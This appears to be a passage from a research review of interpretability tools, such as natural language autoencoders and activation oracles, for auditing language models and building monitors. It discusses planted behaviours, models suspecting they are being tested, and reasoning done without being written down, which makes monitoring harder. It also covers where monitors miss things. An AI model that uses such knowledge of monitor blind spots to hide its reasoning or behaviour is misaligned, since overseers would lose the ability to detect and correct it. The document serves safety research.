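Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results to test interpretability tools. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs, Claude could also call a tool up to five times. The table covers 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma and includes two other models as predictors. Each score is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that matters than to a randomly chosen edit that does not.

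| Information given to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the results, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and for different numbers of tool calls. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, also without success. The research team included people who had developed activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so it had no obvious reason to bias the tests against the tools.

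The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 answered more often that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The autoencoder's descriptions helped in some cases but not in others. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma knew of MiniLM's limitation, and the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder would not help.

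In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer, so the predictor wrongly answered that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

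The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely said that one caused the other. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions stated the cause for only 3 (0.6%). Vaguer clues were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from reading the conversation, which is the limit Zhong and colleagues described.

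Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tools had done better on planted behaviours. A model with a planted behaviour often represents concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. If researchers have trained a model to keep a particular word secret, for example, an auditor can look for active concepts that the user never raised. But the cause of the mistake with the random number was in the prompt, so the auditor had to work out which of the prompt's many details was responsible.

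The study's results cover only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. They also did not test gradient attribution, the only kind of tool that helped in *Pando*. Finally, they could only use behaviours whose cause a prompt edit could reveal. White-box tools should matter most when no such edit exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it internally represented the situation as a likely test, without mentioning this in its output.

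### Audits and monitors at Anthropic

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report more encouraging evidence from using natural language autoencoders on a much larger model. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Following this lead, the team found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

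They also gave the tool to AI agents auditing the model from Marks and colleagues' game. These agents found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents without the tool, even without access to the training data. But the misbehaviour was planted, so the result does not contradict Karvonen and colleagues' finding on natural behaviours.

Because the descriptions can contain false details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the tool mainly for generating hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors need it for that. They described four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. In at least 60% of attempts, the first three guesses included the cause the autoencoder had pointed to. Auditors who have noticed a strange behaviour can often guess its cause, and mainly need help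 deciding which guess is right. However, the test used only four cases, and in all of them the answer seems fairly natural in hindsight.

It is harder to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared situations in which suspicion should be more or less likely. The tool's descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers had made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the tool detects something real, but it does not show how often the tool is wrong about individual conversations.

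The models in the uplift experiments were also small by current standards, with 2 billion parameters in *Pando*, 70 billion in *AuditBench*, and 8 and 27 billion in the main tests with CHIVE. Larger models may be harder to audit from their outputs alone. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that AI companies increasingly worry about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If outputs and written reasoning reveal less, a white-box tool can add more, provided that it can extract the information they leave out.

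According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors on its production models. Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

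A monitor can be useful even if it misses a lot, because people can investigate what it flags and other safeguards may catch some of the rest. But an auditor who wants to report that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour needs to know how often the tool would miss such behaviour. None of these experiments establishes that rate for natural behaviours in the largest models.
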